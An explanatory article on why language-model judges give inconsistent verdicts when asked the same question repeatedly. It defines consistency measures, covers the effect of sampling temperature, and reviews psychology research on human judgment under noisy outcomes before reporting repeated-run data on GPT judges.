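# Why AI judges give inconsistent verdicts on noisy, hard-to-predict questions

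## What counts as an inconsistent verdict, and what makes a question noisy?

An AI judge is a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) used to score an answer, pick the better of two, or decide who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Developers use AI judges to rank competing models and to provide feedback for training new ones, and members of the public bring their private disputes to chatbots. An AI judge sometimes gives a different verdict when asked the same question again. People do this too, and psychologists have long studied whether they do it more when the thing they are judging is hard to predict. Asking whether AI judges share that pattern requires clear definitions, because the literature uses both "inconsistent" and "noisy" in several senses.

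In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four language models more than 2,900 accounts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who is to blame. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. In one account, a man is making tea, and his girlfriend, who often suffers badly from anxiety after caffeine, asks for an Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it. She feels judged, and he wonders whether he was wrong to question her. Three models answered that no one was at fault, and one blamed the girlfriend. When the researchers replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models blamed him.

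Now suppose that one of these models gets the tea story twice, word for word, and answers "no one at fault" the first time and "narrator at fault" the second. Nobody has edited the story and no other model is involved. That is a lapse in self-consistency, meaning how often one judge gives the same verdict on the same question when asked again. (Engineers also use the word for a technique that takes a vote over a model's several attempts at a problem, which is a different thing.)

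### Agreeing with oneself, agreeing with others, being right

A judge could call the tea a no-fault case ten times out of ten and still differ from every other model, and all of them could be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly repeatable and always wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. Its verdicts would never change between runs, but they would carry no information about the answers. Two of the 21 judges they tested partly resembled this one. Both repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability coefficient above 0.95, but favoured one position by more than ten percentage points over an even split.

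Accuracy does depend on self-consistency, though. If a question has one right answer, a judge whose verdicts split 6–4 is wrong at least four times in ten. Self-consistency therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy but no lower one. It also limits agreement between judges, because two judges whose own verdicts vary will often disagree by chance.

The tea question may have no right answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva start from the premise that "correctness" is undefined in moral judgment, so a changed verdict can't be dismissed as random error around the truth. We can still measure whether a judge agrees with itself, with other judges, and with people. Some writers think a judge's disagreement with itself is enough to show that it is unreliable. The 2023 article *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats giving the same advice on the same issue as an uncontroversial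 requirement for any reliable adviser.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error in judgment. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. Noise is "unwanted variability in judgments", a definition that *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) quotes from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Asking a judge the same question again exposes noise, and taking the majority verdict over many runs reduces it, but repetition doesn't remove bias.

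### Ten verdicts, several numbers

Suppose a judge is given the tea story ten times and returns "no one at fault" nine times and "narrator at fault" once. On a harder dilemma, its ten verdicts split 6–4. How inconsistent is the judge?

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict ÷ number of runs)

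That gives 10% for the 9–1 split and 40% for the 6–4 split. The maximum is 50% with two possible verdicts and 80% with five.

Other authors use "flip rate" for different quantities. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) counts the pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs. In the 9–1 split, the odd verdict differs from each of the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%. In the 6–4 split, 24 pairs disagree, or 53%. Yagubyan's measure gives 10% and 40% for the same verdicts. Norman and colleagues use "position flip rate" for the share of verdicts that change when the two answers trade places, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's flip rates mostly count verdicts that changed after an edit to the story or the instructions. These last two measure sensitivity to presentation rather than consistency across repeated runs. "Flip rate" on its own is best kept for Yagubyan's measure.

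Test–retest agreement counts the pairs that match instead of those that differ. Two runs picked at random match 80% of the time for the 9–1 split and 47% of the time for the 6–4 split. A stricter variant requires three runs to give the same verdict. Three runs picked at random from the ten do so 70% of the time for the 9–1 split and 20% of the time for the 6–4 split.

Entropy measures how widely the verdicts spread. Writing p for the share of runs that went to each verdict,

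H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when every run agrees and one bit when the runs split evenly between two verdicts. The 9–1 split comes to 0.47 bits and the 6–4 split to 0.97. Unlike the flip rate, entropy also depends on how the minority runs are divided. A judge that splits 6–2–2 over three verdicts has the same 40% flip rate as one that splits 6–4, but its entropy is 1.37 bits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva divide entropy by its largest possible value, so that 1 means an even spread over all five of their verdicts. On that scale, the 9–1 split scores 0.20 and the 6–4 split 0.42.

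None of these numbers allows for luck. A judge that answers "no one at fault" nine times in ten whatever the story will match itself on 82% of pairs without having attended to anything. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, strips out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the judge uses each verdict over a whole set of questions, so kappa can't measure consistency on a single question. On a test where the judge leans toward one verdict for half the questions and the opposite verdict for the rest, two unrelated verdicts would match half the time. Kappa is then 0.60 if every question splits 9–1, but −0.07, no better than chance, if every question splits 6–4.

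| Measure | Verdicts split 9–1 | Verdicts split 6–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 10% | 40% |
| Pairs of runs that differ | 20% | 53% |
| Test–retest agreement | 80% | 47% |
| Three runs all match | 70% | 20% |
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Entropy as a share of the maximum for five verdicts | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Cohen's kappa, on the balanced test described above | 0.60 | −0.07 |

Kappa serves just as well for comparing a judge with people, and there the correction is large. Norman and colleagues calculate that a judge matching human labels 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a common test of judges, has a kappa of only about 0.48. (Some of that drop probably comes from ties, which their raw percentage leaves out. With two evenly used verdicts, 85% would work out at 0.70.)

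A mean flip rate of 10% could describe a judge that splits 9–1 on every question, or one that is unanimous on three questions in four and splits 6–4 on the fourth. Ayyagari therefore reports separately the share of questions on which a judge ever changes its verdict and how much its verdicts vary on those questions. That share grows with the number of runs, so it is comparable only between studies that ran each question equally often. The flip rate also understates inconsistency when runs are few, because it is measured against whichever verdict was most common in those runs. A judge that chose by tossing a fair coin would have an average flip rate of about 38% over ten runs, not 50%. The share of differing pairs does not have this bias.

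### What temperature does to the count

Every one of these figures also depends on a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token it computes a score, z, and the software divides every score by the temperature, T, before converting the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The model then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A temperature of T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between them, so the model draws the most likely token more often, and raising it narrows the gaps.

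Suppose the verdict is a single token and the model's probabilities for the two possible verdicts are 60% and 40% at T = 1. At T = 0.4, the setting van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, they become 73% and 27%. A 90–10 split becomes 99.6–0.4, so the less likely verdict would rarely appear in ten runs. The model is the same at both settings, but the lower temperature reduces how much of its answer spread (the division of its probability among the possible verdicts) is visible in repeated runs. When a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, temperature also affects each token of the explanation, which makes the effect on the verdict harder to calculate.

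Token scores can't be divided by a temperature of zero, so by convention temperature zero means taking the highest-scoring token at every step, with no random draw. In principle, this makes a judge perfectly repeatable, so a 60–40 judge would look as steady as a 99–1 judge. In practice, a little variation remains. Ayyagari found that judges at temperature zero changed verdicts even with the model version held fixed, and suspects the serving machinery. For instance, rounding differences that depend on which other requests the computer is handling at the same moment can tip a near-tie between two tokens. Ayyagari's experiments measure the effect but don't isolate its cause.

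### Three kinds of noisy question

So far the noise has been in the judge. A question can be noisy as well, and that phrase covers at least three situations.

The outcome of some questions depends partly on chance. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each would survive. Two patients with matching slides can live for very different lengths of time, for reasons the slides do not show, so anyone learning from such records sees the same slide evidence paired with different survival times. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the purest example, a dice roll. The physicians' case is more typical because the unpredictability depends on the information they had, and a further blood test might have reduced it.

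Some questions have a fixed answer but are labelled incorrectly. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat each label that a human annotator gives an item as a measurement with an error, and divide that error into three parts. The first comes from the item. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't specify whether the bird or the cage can talk, so even careful readers will make mistakes. The second comes from the annotator, who may lack the medical knowledge to assess a claim about vitamin D and so get it wrong every time. The third comes from the occasion and is the human counterpart of an AI judge's flips. For example, an annotator correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on Monday, but marks it as false on Tuesday because they are tired or distracted.

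Informed people also disagree on some questions without anyone making a mistake. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call this human label variation. For example, when two annotators judge which of two chatbot replies is better, one may care more about accuracy and the other about tact. Such disagreement is common in moral dilemmas. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises an earlier dataset, SCRUPLES, with 625,000 human evaluations of 32,000 dilemmas from the same kind of forum as the tea story; many everyday norms in it lacked a strict consensus. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) scores each dilemma from 0.5, where commenters split evenly, to 1.0, where they all agree. One minus that score is a flip rate across people, which can be compared with a judge's flip rate across runs.

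Chance, error and disagreement call for different responses. More information sometimes helps with chance, and correction helps with error. When people disagree, there is no single answer to correct towards, and it is less clear that a judge should be consistent. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread among people. By that standard, a judge that gave the same verdict ten times out of ten on a dilemma that splits people 60–40 would do badly. But a split among annotators looks the same whatever caused it. Research cited by Xu and colleagues found that in two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those.

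### Why disagreement is only a stand-in

The explanation most worth testing is that AI judges give inconsistent verdicts because they were trained on noisy targets. A training target is the answer or label that a model is trained to produce for a given input, and it is noisy if it varies for reasons the input does not reveal. Outsiders can rarely measure this noise directly, so researchers look at how much people disagree about a question and hope that this disagreement correlates with the noise in the targets.

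Disagreement among people and noise in the training labels may not be closely related. Xu and colleagues report that the major public preference datasets either had one annotator per example or merged several annotators' views into a single label. Suppose people divide 90–10 on one kind of dilemma and 60–40 on another. With a single annotator for each case, the minority view becomes the target 10% of the time for the first kind and 40% for the second. With a majority vote of five annotators, it becomes the target under 1% and about 32% of the time. Majority voting can therefore remove nearly all the label noise caused by mild disagreement but only some of the noise caused by serious disagreement, and we can't tell from forum votes which procedure a developer used.

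It is also hard to find out which procedure a developer followed. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they had trained them. Annotators also supply only part of what a model learns. Developers gathered most of its text passively, without anyone recording separate judgments of the same case. A link between human disagreement and unsteady verdicts would be only indirect evidence about noisy targets. It could also arise because contested dilemmas are hard, or because the story leaves out something that matters.

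### The lens model

Psychologists who study judgment under uncertainty have a framework, the lens model, that separates noise in the question from noise in the judge. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and, before him, his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, a person cannot see the thing to be judged and must infer it from visible but imperfect signs, called cues. For the physicians, the cues are the features of the slide and the outcome is months of survival. The cues sit between the outcome and the judgment like a lens. They relate more or less strongly to the outcome, and the person uses them to form the judgment.

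In the usual statistical version, researchers fit two linear regressions to the same cues, which amounts to finding the weighted sum of cues that best predicts the outcome and the weighted sum that best predicts the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that links them:

ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Here ra is achievement, the correlation between judgments and outcomes. Re is environmental predictability, or how well the weighted cues predict the outcome. Rs is how well weighted cues predict the judgments, which psychologists interpret as the judge's consistency. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, so it is high when the judge's cue weights are similar to those that best predict the outcome. C is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions, and it is often close to zero.

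Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks. The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and 0.05 for C. With these averages, the equation gives an achievement of about 0.53, near the observed average of 0.55. If this typical judge were perfectly consistent, with Rs at 1, the predicted achievement would rise to 0.64. If the judge's weights were also perfect, it would rise to 0.79, the predictability of the task, and only better cues could raise it further. Bias does not appear in the equation because a constant error does not affect correlations, as Doherty and colleagues point out, so the thermometer that reads two degrees too high would still score 1.

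The lens model has the same problem with AI judges as it has with people. Rs measures how well a linear rule fits a judge's verdicts, which is different from whether the judge gives the same verdict twice. Suppose a judge always blames the narrator if he both broke a promise and hid the fact, and never blames him otherwise. If each of those is true in half the stories, independently of the other, the judge's Rs is 0.82, about the human average, because no weighted sum exactly reproduces an "and" rule. A judge that blamed him for one or the other but not both would have an Rs of zero, despite being perfectly repeatable. Doherty and colleagues suggest 1 − Rs² as an estimate of a judge's variation from one occasion to the next. For the "and" judge, that estimate is a third of the total variance, although its verdicts don't vary between occasions at all.

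Rs also falls when a judge responds to something the researcher left off the list of cues, which seems likely with a long personal story. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, also object that the equation assumes one fixed set of weights throughout, so it cannot show when someone who is still learning changes how they use the cues. Repeating identical cases avoids these problems, and it is easy to do with an AI judge, which can start each run with no memory of the last. People remember their earlier answers, so much of the evidence about human consistency takes the form of Rs. A low Rs can mean that the judge is inconsistent or only that the judge's rule is not a weighted sum.

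## Why do people judge less consistently when outcomes are harder to predict?

In the 1970s the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that people who learn from less predictable outcomes judge less consistently. This is odd, because people can give consistent answers even when outcomes are unpredictable. Suppose it rains on 70% of days that begin with a certain kind of sky. A forecaster who says "rain" on every such day will be right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do from the sky alone. One who says "rain" on a random 70% of those days and "dry" on the rest will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

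Brehmer used cue probability learning experiments, in which a person sees one or more cues on each trial, guesses a number or a category, and usually learns the right answer before the next trial. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) traces their early history. In Todd and Hammond's 1965 version, 72 students looked at cards showing a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. They used the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and pointer as cues to estimate a number on the back of each card. The experimenter chooses how closely the number follows the cues, and can make it harder to predict by adding more randomness.

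People learn such tasks fairly well. In another 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The best possible guesses would have correlated 0.83 with the outcomes, and people's guesses correlated about 0.73. People gave the cues weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, compared with ideal weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Their consistency (Rs in the lens model) was about 0.90. The ideal is 1, because someone who has settled on the right weights has no reason to depart from them, however noisy the outcomes are.

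Perhaps people vary their answers because they are looking for a pattern that isn't there. Peterson and Ulehla (1965) had 21 people generate the outcomes by throwing a die, which made it unreasonable to expect a hidden pattern, and gave another 21 a sequence arranged in advance. The dice throwers chose the most likely outcome more often. Telling people about chance seems to do less. *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks* (Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, 1978) reports four experiments in which telling people that the task was probabilistic did not change their approach. *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks* (Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, 1980) reports that framing the task around a subject people regard as uncertain didn't change their general approach either. Throwing the die yourself may be more convincing than reading an instruction, although the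 tasks also differed in other ways.

Having to learn from cues could also make judgments erratic. When outcomes are noisier, people need more past cases to work out the right weights, and they may not be able to keep track of all those cases. They may also still be learning when the experimenter measures their consistency. Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 29 nurses a task in which the most important cue and the worthless one swapped importance after 100 trials. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 trials, but after the switch they took until the third block of 20 to do so. A single regression over all 200 trials would count this change of weights as inconsistency.

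Feedback on outcomes can also make people less consistent. The noisier the outcomes, the more often a good rule will appear to fail, so a person who drops a rule after every bad result will switch rules more often. In Todd and Hammond's experiment, students did better when they could compare their own use of the cues with the cues' true importance than when they learned only the outcomes. Learning the outcomes as well did not help them further.

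### Forecasts from jagged curves

In 1995 Nigel Harvey, a psychologist at University College London, looked for Brehmer's effect in a task without these complications. People saw a sine wave (a curve that rises and falls at regular intervals) with random noise added, and had to forecast the next points. The noisier the series, the more widely their forecasts scattered. The design ruled out memory overload, because the past points stayed visible, and learning or rule switching after feedback, because nobody found out how a forecast had turned out before making the next one.

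In a second experiment, Harvey asked people to simulate the series by producing points that could pass for its continuation. People simulating a noisy series should include the noise, which forecasters should leave out by following the smooth curve. Harvey concluded that the forecasters had reproduced the noise along with the pattern.

This habit makes forecasts worse. If the noise in a series has a standard deviation of 10, a forecaster who draws the correct smooth curve will typically miss by about 10. One who adds independent noise of the same size will typically miss by about 14, because the variances add (10² + 10² = 200). In lens model terms, the second forecaster's consistency has fallen to the same level as the series' predictability. If predictability is 0.8, the smooth forecasts correlate 0.8 with the outcomes, and the forecasts with added noise correlate only 0.64.

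*Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes the same behaviour in business. If monthly demand for a product fluctuates around a constant level, the best forecast is the same number every month, which is a flat line on a chart. People find a flat line strange next to a jagged history, so they add variation to their forecasts.

*Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience* (Theochari, 2013), a doctoral thesis that Harvey supervised, gives two possible reasons why people add noise to their forecasts. They may want the forecasts to look typical of the series, or they may be trying to predict patterns that they mistakenly see in its noise. One could test this by showing several people the same noisy series. If they all saw the same false pattern, their forecasts would tend to stray from the underlying curve in the same direction, whereas noise added for realism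 should differ from person to person.

Some of the scatter could come from forecasters who are consistent. Theochari describes research by Bolger and Harvey, who found that when a series has no trend, people start from its last point and adjust towards its average. In a noisy series, the last point may be far from the average. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the midpoint between the two. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, their forecasts for different series will vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and if it is 20, they will vary by 10. But this forecaster would give the same answer to the same graph every time. Starting from the last point is a good explanation of differences between series, but it is harder to see how it would produce a jagged line within one run of forecasts.

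Harvey measured scatter across forecasts, which is not quite the same as people changing their answers when a question is repeated. If people add noise at random, they will presumably draw a different jagged line when they see the same series again. This is a reasonable inference from Harvey's conclusion, but confirming it would require showing people the same series twice.

### A correlation close to zero

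Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no relationship between how consistently people judge (Rs) and how predictable the outcomes are (Re). The correlation across their 259 task environments was only 0.08, whereas the two would rise and fall together if people generally reproduced the noise in what they judge. Predictability also had a correlation of only −0.01 with G, the match between people's cue weights and the best ones. They conclude that people can use the cues about equally well in noisy and predictable environments.

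The low correlation means that consistency and predictability mostly didn't go together from one task to the next, although their averages were almost equal. Karelaia and Hogarth say the similar averages suggest a kind of overall probability matching, like that of the forecaster who says "rain" on 70% of days, but averages can be equal without the two varying together across tasks. If we treat the 259 environments as a random sample, which Karelaia and Hogarth point out they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.20. Even at the upper end, predictability would account for only 4% of the variation in consistency.

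This is evidence against Brehmer's and Harvey's conclusions, but it doesn't refute them. Harvey made the series noisier while keeping the task the same. The environments in the meta-analysis also differ in the number of cues, the subject matter and the expertise of the people judging, and these differences can hide an effect of predictability. Suppose one laboratory runs an easy task at predictabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 and finds consistencies of 0.85 and 0.95. Another runs a difficult task at 0.8 and 1.0 and finds 0.75 and 0.85. Consistency rises with predictability in both laboratories, but the correlation across all four results is about −0.2.

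Other features of a task also seem to matter a good deal. In 1963 Uhl gave students seven noise-free tasks, in which three cues fully determined the outcome. According to Holzworth's summary, the students still performed much better when the differences between the cue weights were large.

Consistency also depends on the person. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance managers judged the same 200 candidate profiles. Rs ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across managers, and predictability can't explain that range because they all had the same task. Karelaia and Hogarth mostly had only the average for each environment, typically across about 19 people, so they could not examine differences between individuals. In studies with several blocks of learning trials, they used the last block to measure general performance. If noise makes people inconsistent mainly while they are learning,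 that choice would hide some of the effect.

Predictability is easier to link to accuracy than to consistency. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation, and found that a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of accuracy. Differences between the tasks were much larger than differences between the forecasters. But we would expect this from the lens model equation even if every forecaster were equally consistent on both tasks.

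The evidence for Brehmer's effect therefore comes from experiments that varied only the noise in the task. There is little evidence that people who work in noisy fields are generally less consistent than people who work in predictable ones.

### Rules and remembered cases

Harvey's conclusion also leaves open how noise from past outcomes gets into a new judgment. It may enter through memory for individual cases. *Competitive Retrieval Strategy Causes Multimodal Response Distributions in Multiple-Cue Judgments* (Albrecht, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a judge sentencing a robber. The judge could apply a rule, a general way of combining the features of a case, by weighing the damage done and whether the robber showed remorse. Or the judge could recall similar robberies and their sentences. Psychologists call a past case stored in memory with its outcome an exemplar.

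In most models of this kind, the rule is a weighted sum of the cues, as in the lens model. The exemplar estimate is an average of past outcomes in which similar cases count for more:

exemplar estimate = Σ (similarity × outcome) ÷ Σ similarity

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

Distance measures how much the cues of the past case differ from those of the new one, and c sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Suppose the judge remembers two robberies, one at a distance of 1 that got a two-year sentence and one at a distance of 2 that got six years. With c = 1, the nearer case gets 73% of the weight, and the estimated sentence is about 3.1 years. With c = 3, it gets 95%, and the estimate falls to 2.2 years.

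People often seem to use both processes. Bröder, Gräf and Kieslich (2017), in *Measuring the relative contributions of rule-based and exemplar-based processes in judgment*, proposed a simple way to combine them. In the notation of Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments*, it is:

judgment = α × exemplar estimate + (1 − α) × rule estimate

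Here α runs from 0, for a person who uses only the rule, to 1, for a person who uses only remembered cases. (Bröder and colleagues attach α to the rule instead, so their values run the other way.)

Bröder and colleagues tested whether the formula measures something real by having people judge how ill imaginary patients were from four symptoms. They told some participants to work out the mathematical rule and others to memorise the patients, and the estimated mixture of rule use and memory shifted as expected. The method works partly because the two processes give different answers for extreme cases. During training, nobody saw a patient with all four symptoms, whose true severity was 83. Only a rule can produce a number higher than any in the training cases, because an average of remembered outcomes can't exceed the highest of them.

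People tend to look at the place where they first saw something when they try to recall it, so Seitz and colleagues looked for signs of memory use in eye movements. They taught 48 students the values of four figures, each in its own corner of the screen, and then asked them to judge new figures while the corners were blank. The students whose answers relied more on similarity also looked more at the blank corners. The correlation was modest (a Kendall's τ of 0.25), but it links the formula to behaviour other than the judgments.

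An item's similarity to earlier ones can influence people even when they have a perfect rule. Bröder and colleagues cite four experiments by Hahn and others in which a simple rule always gave the right category, yet resemblance to earlier items on irrelevant features still affected people's speed or accuracy. Remembered outcomes may plausibly also affect judgments in noisy tasks, where the rule is less obvious.

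In an older study, by contrast, people's answers varied only slightly from trial to trial even when random pairing made the task about as noisy as a task can be. In 1963 Carroll had people learn pairs of positions, each a mark in one place matched to a mark in another. For half the groups the pairing was random. Holzworth reports that these groups' answers still changed smoothly with the first mark, and there was no evidence that people corrected them towards the individual pairs they had studied. If they had relied mainly on remembered pairs, their answers should have jumped around as the pairs did.

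How much people rely on exemplars depends on the task. Seitz and colleagues found that people relied more on similarity when the cues had to be multiplied than when they could be added. Bröder and colleagues say that people generally prefer rules but turn to exemplars when it is hard to work out how the cues relate to the outcome. Noise presumably makes that relationship harder to work out, so it might increase α as well as the spread of the remembered outcomes.

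### One remembered case or all of them

Whether exemplars can explain changed answers depends on how people retrieve them. Suppose the rule gives 50 and α is 0.4. A person remembers three past cases that resemble the new one equally closely, and they ended at 48, 50 and 52. If the person recalls just one of them at random, the judgment will be 49.2, 50 or 50.8:

0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 50 = 49.2

The standard deviation of these answers is about 0.65. If the three cases had instead ended at 30, 50 and 70, the possible judgments would be 42, 50 and 58, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The person's answers would vary ten times as much, even though the rule, α and the average of the past outcomes are unchanged.

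If the person instead averages all three cases, the exemplar estimate is 50 in both situations and the judgment is 50 every time. Averaging therefore can't explain why someone changes their answer to the same question. For the answer to change, what the person retrieves must vary, or something else must.

Averaging could still produce Brehmer's result, because he also measured consistency with Rs, which comes from fitting one weighted sum to a person's judgments of many different cases. Each case may bring different exemplars to mind, and the noise in their outcomes doesn't average out completely, so the judgments will stray from the weighted sum. Suppose the part of the outcome that the cues determine has a standard deviation of 10, and the person's rule captures it perfectly. For every new case, the person remembers three others with practically the same cues, and α is 0.4. The results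 below are for noise in the outcomes with a standard deviation of 2 or 20.

| | Outcome noise of 2 | Outcome noise of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability (Re) | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Rs, averaging three cases | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Rs, retrieving one case | 0.997 | 0.78 |
| Typical spread of repeated answers, averaging | 0 | 0 |
| Typical spread of repeated answers, retrieving one | 0.65 | 6.5 |

The usual measure of consistency, Rs, is lower in the noisier task both for a person who averages past cases and for one who recalls a single case each time. Only the second person would change their answers if asked the same questions again. A drop in Rs is therefore weak evidence that people contradict themselves more after learning from noisy outcomes.

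Albrecht and colleagues call these two possibilities integrative and competitive retrieval. Most exemplar models of judgment use integrative retrieval, in which every stored case contributes to the answer. Many theories of memory instead use competitive retrieval, in which the person recalls only one case and is more likely to recall a similar one. The two can be hard to tell apart because the average answer over many competitive retrievals is the same as the single integrative answer. When people sort items into categories, even the full pattern of responses can be the same. Suppose a new item's similarity to members of category A adds up to 3, and its similarity to members of category B adds up to 1. The classic exemplar models and competitive retrieval both imply that the person will choose A 75% of the time.

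Numerical judgments make it easier to tell whether people average similar past cases or recall one at a time. If a new case resembles two past cases that ended at 30 and 70, a person who averages them will give answers in one cluster, with some spread from other errors, while a person who recalls one case at a time should give answers in two clusters. Albrecht and colleagues built a model in which a person first recalls a single past case and then adjusts its value using what they know about the cues. In their second experiment, individual participants' answers had multiple peaks, as the model predicts. They also confirmed that how much people's answers varied depended on how far apart the similar past cases were.

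The second result is important because switching between a rule and exemplars can also produce two peaks. Seitz and colleagues note that α can be either the weight a person gives to exemplars within one judgment or the probability of relying on exemplars rather than the rule on a given occasion. If the rule gives 50, the exemplars average 60, and the person uses the exemplars 40% of the time, the answers will cluster at 50 and 60, even though the person averages the exemplars whenever they use them. But moving the exemplars further apart around the same average would make answers more variable under competitive retrieval and not under switching.

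The eye-tracking study only partly fits competitive retrieval. Seitz and colleagues found that people usually looked at the location of just one exemplar in a given trial, which suggests that they weren't consulting all four. But that exemplar was usually the one most similar to the new figure, and a person who always recalls the most similar case will give the same answer every time. Competitive retrieval can explain changed answers only if people sometimes recall less similar cases.

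### Variation without remembered cases

People also change their answers when no past case is involved. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues review experiments in which people chose between the same two gambles more than once. When the gambles had similar expected values, people reversed their choice about 25% of the time. Some reversals reflected a gradual drift towards safer options, but even after accounting for this drift, more than 14% of repeated choices were inconsistent. In another study, people were still inconsistent between the 11th and 12th repetitions. Participants could read the amounts and probabilities, so misperceiving them is unlikely to be a cause.

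Some of this inconsistency may come from carelessness. In the precise/not-precise model, a person sometimes applies a rule exactly and otherwise makes an error. If the rule gives 50 and the person is precise 80% of the time, most repeated answers will be exactly 50 and the rest will be scattered around it. This plausibly explains ordinary slips, but it explains why people are less consistent after noisy outcomes only if the noise also makes them less precise.

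Sanborn and colleagues think much of the variation arises in the reasoning itself. They cite a study by Drugowitsch and others in which people combined several uncertain cues. The researchers repeated the same trials to separate random variation from a fixed but mistaken method. About two thirds of the noise in people's behaviour came from random variation in how they combined the evidence.

Their explanation is that the brain deals with uncertainty by sampling, which means considering a few possibilities at random instead of calculating with all of them. This could directly produce Brehmer's effect. If one person has learned that outcomes fall between 48 and 52, another has seen outcomes between 30 and 70, and each answers with a single sample, the second person's answers will vary more because they are drawn from a wider range. Averaging several samples would reduce the variation for both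 people, and averaging four independent samples would halve it.

This kind of sampling makes almost the same prediction as competitive retrieval, since recalling one case at random is also a way of sampling. But a person who samples from a general belief about the outcome can answer 41 or 63 without ever having seen a case with that outcome. Sanborn and colleagues also point out that each sample tends to be close to the one before, so successive answers should be more alike than answers given far apart.

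People may also fall back on a poor first guess when they have little information. De Silva and Thesmar, two finance researchers at MIT, explain noise in stock analysts' forecasts in roughly this way. In their model, forecasters rely more on a biased and noisy default when even a rational forecast would be inaccurate. As in the data, noise in the model increases with volatility, and analysts disagree more about the distant future. However, they define noise as different predictions by people with the same information, which could occur even if each person would make the same prediction every time.

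The studies of rules and exemplars do not show which of these mechanisms causes Brehmer's effect. Bröder and colleagues and Seitz and colleagues gave each training case a fixed value, so they tested how people combine rules and memories, not how people respond to noise. Albrecht and colleagues came closer by examining how the distance between exemplars affects variability, but that is not the same as making outcomes less predictable. A direct test would train two groups on cases with the same cues and the same average outcomes, but with much noisier outcomes for one group, and then ask everyone to judge the same new cases several times. If the noisier group's repeated answers clustered around particular outcomes from training, this would suggest competitive retrieval. If they were spread smoothly over the whole range, sampling from a general belief would be more likely.

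## How often do AI judges change their verdict on the same question?

With the temperature at zero, recent AI judges usually change between 1% and 8% of their verdicts when asked exactly the same question again. They change more at the higher temperatures that many applications use by default. Most of the changes occur on a minority of questions, so a judge that changes few verdicts overall can still answer some questions almost at random.

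### Fifty runs on close comparisons

Yagubyan's study has the most repeats per question. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan reports mean flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% (13.6% overall), but the medians were only 4% and 6%. In the per-question figures, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14. (The paper's summary table instead gives 8 and 10.) Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight pairs, and the highest rates were 46% and 56%. A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

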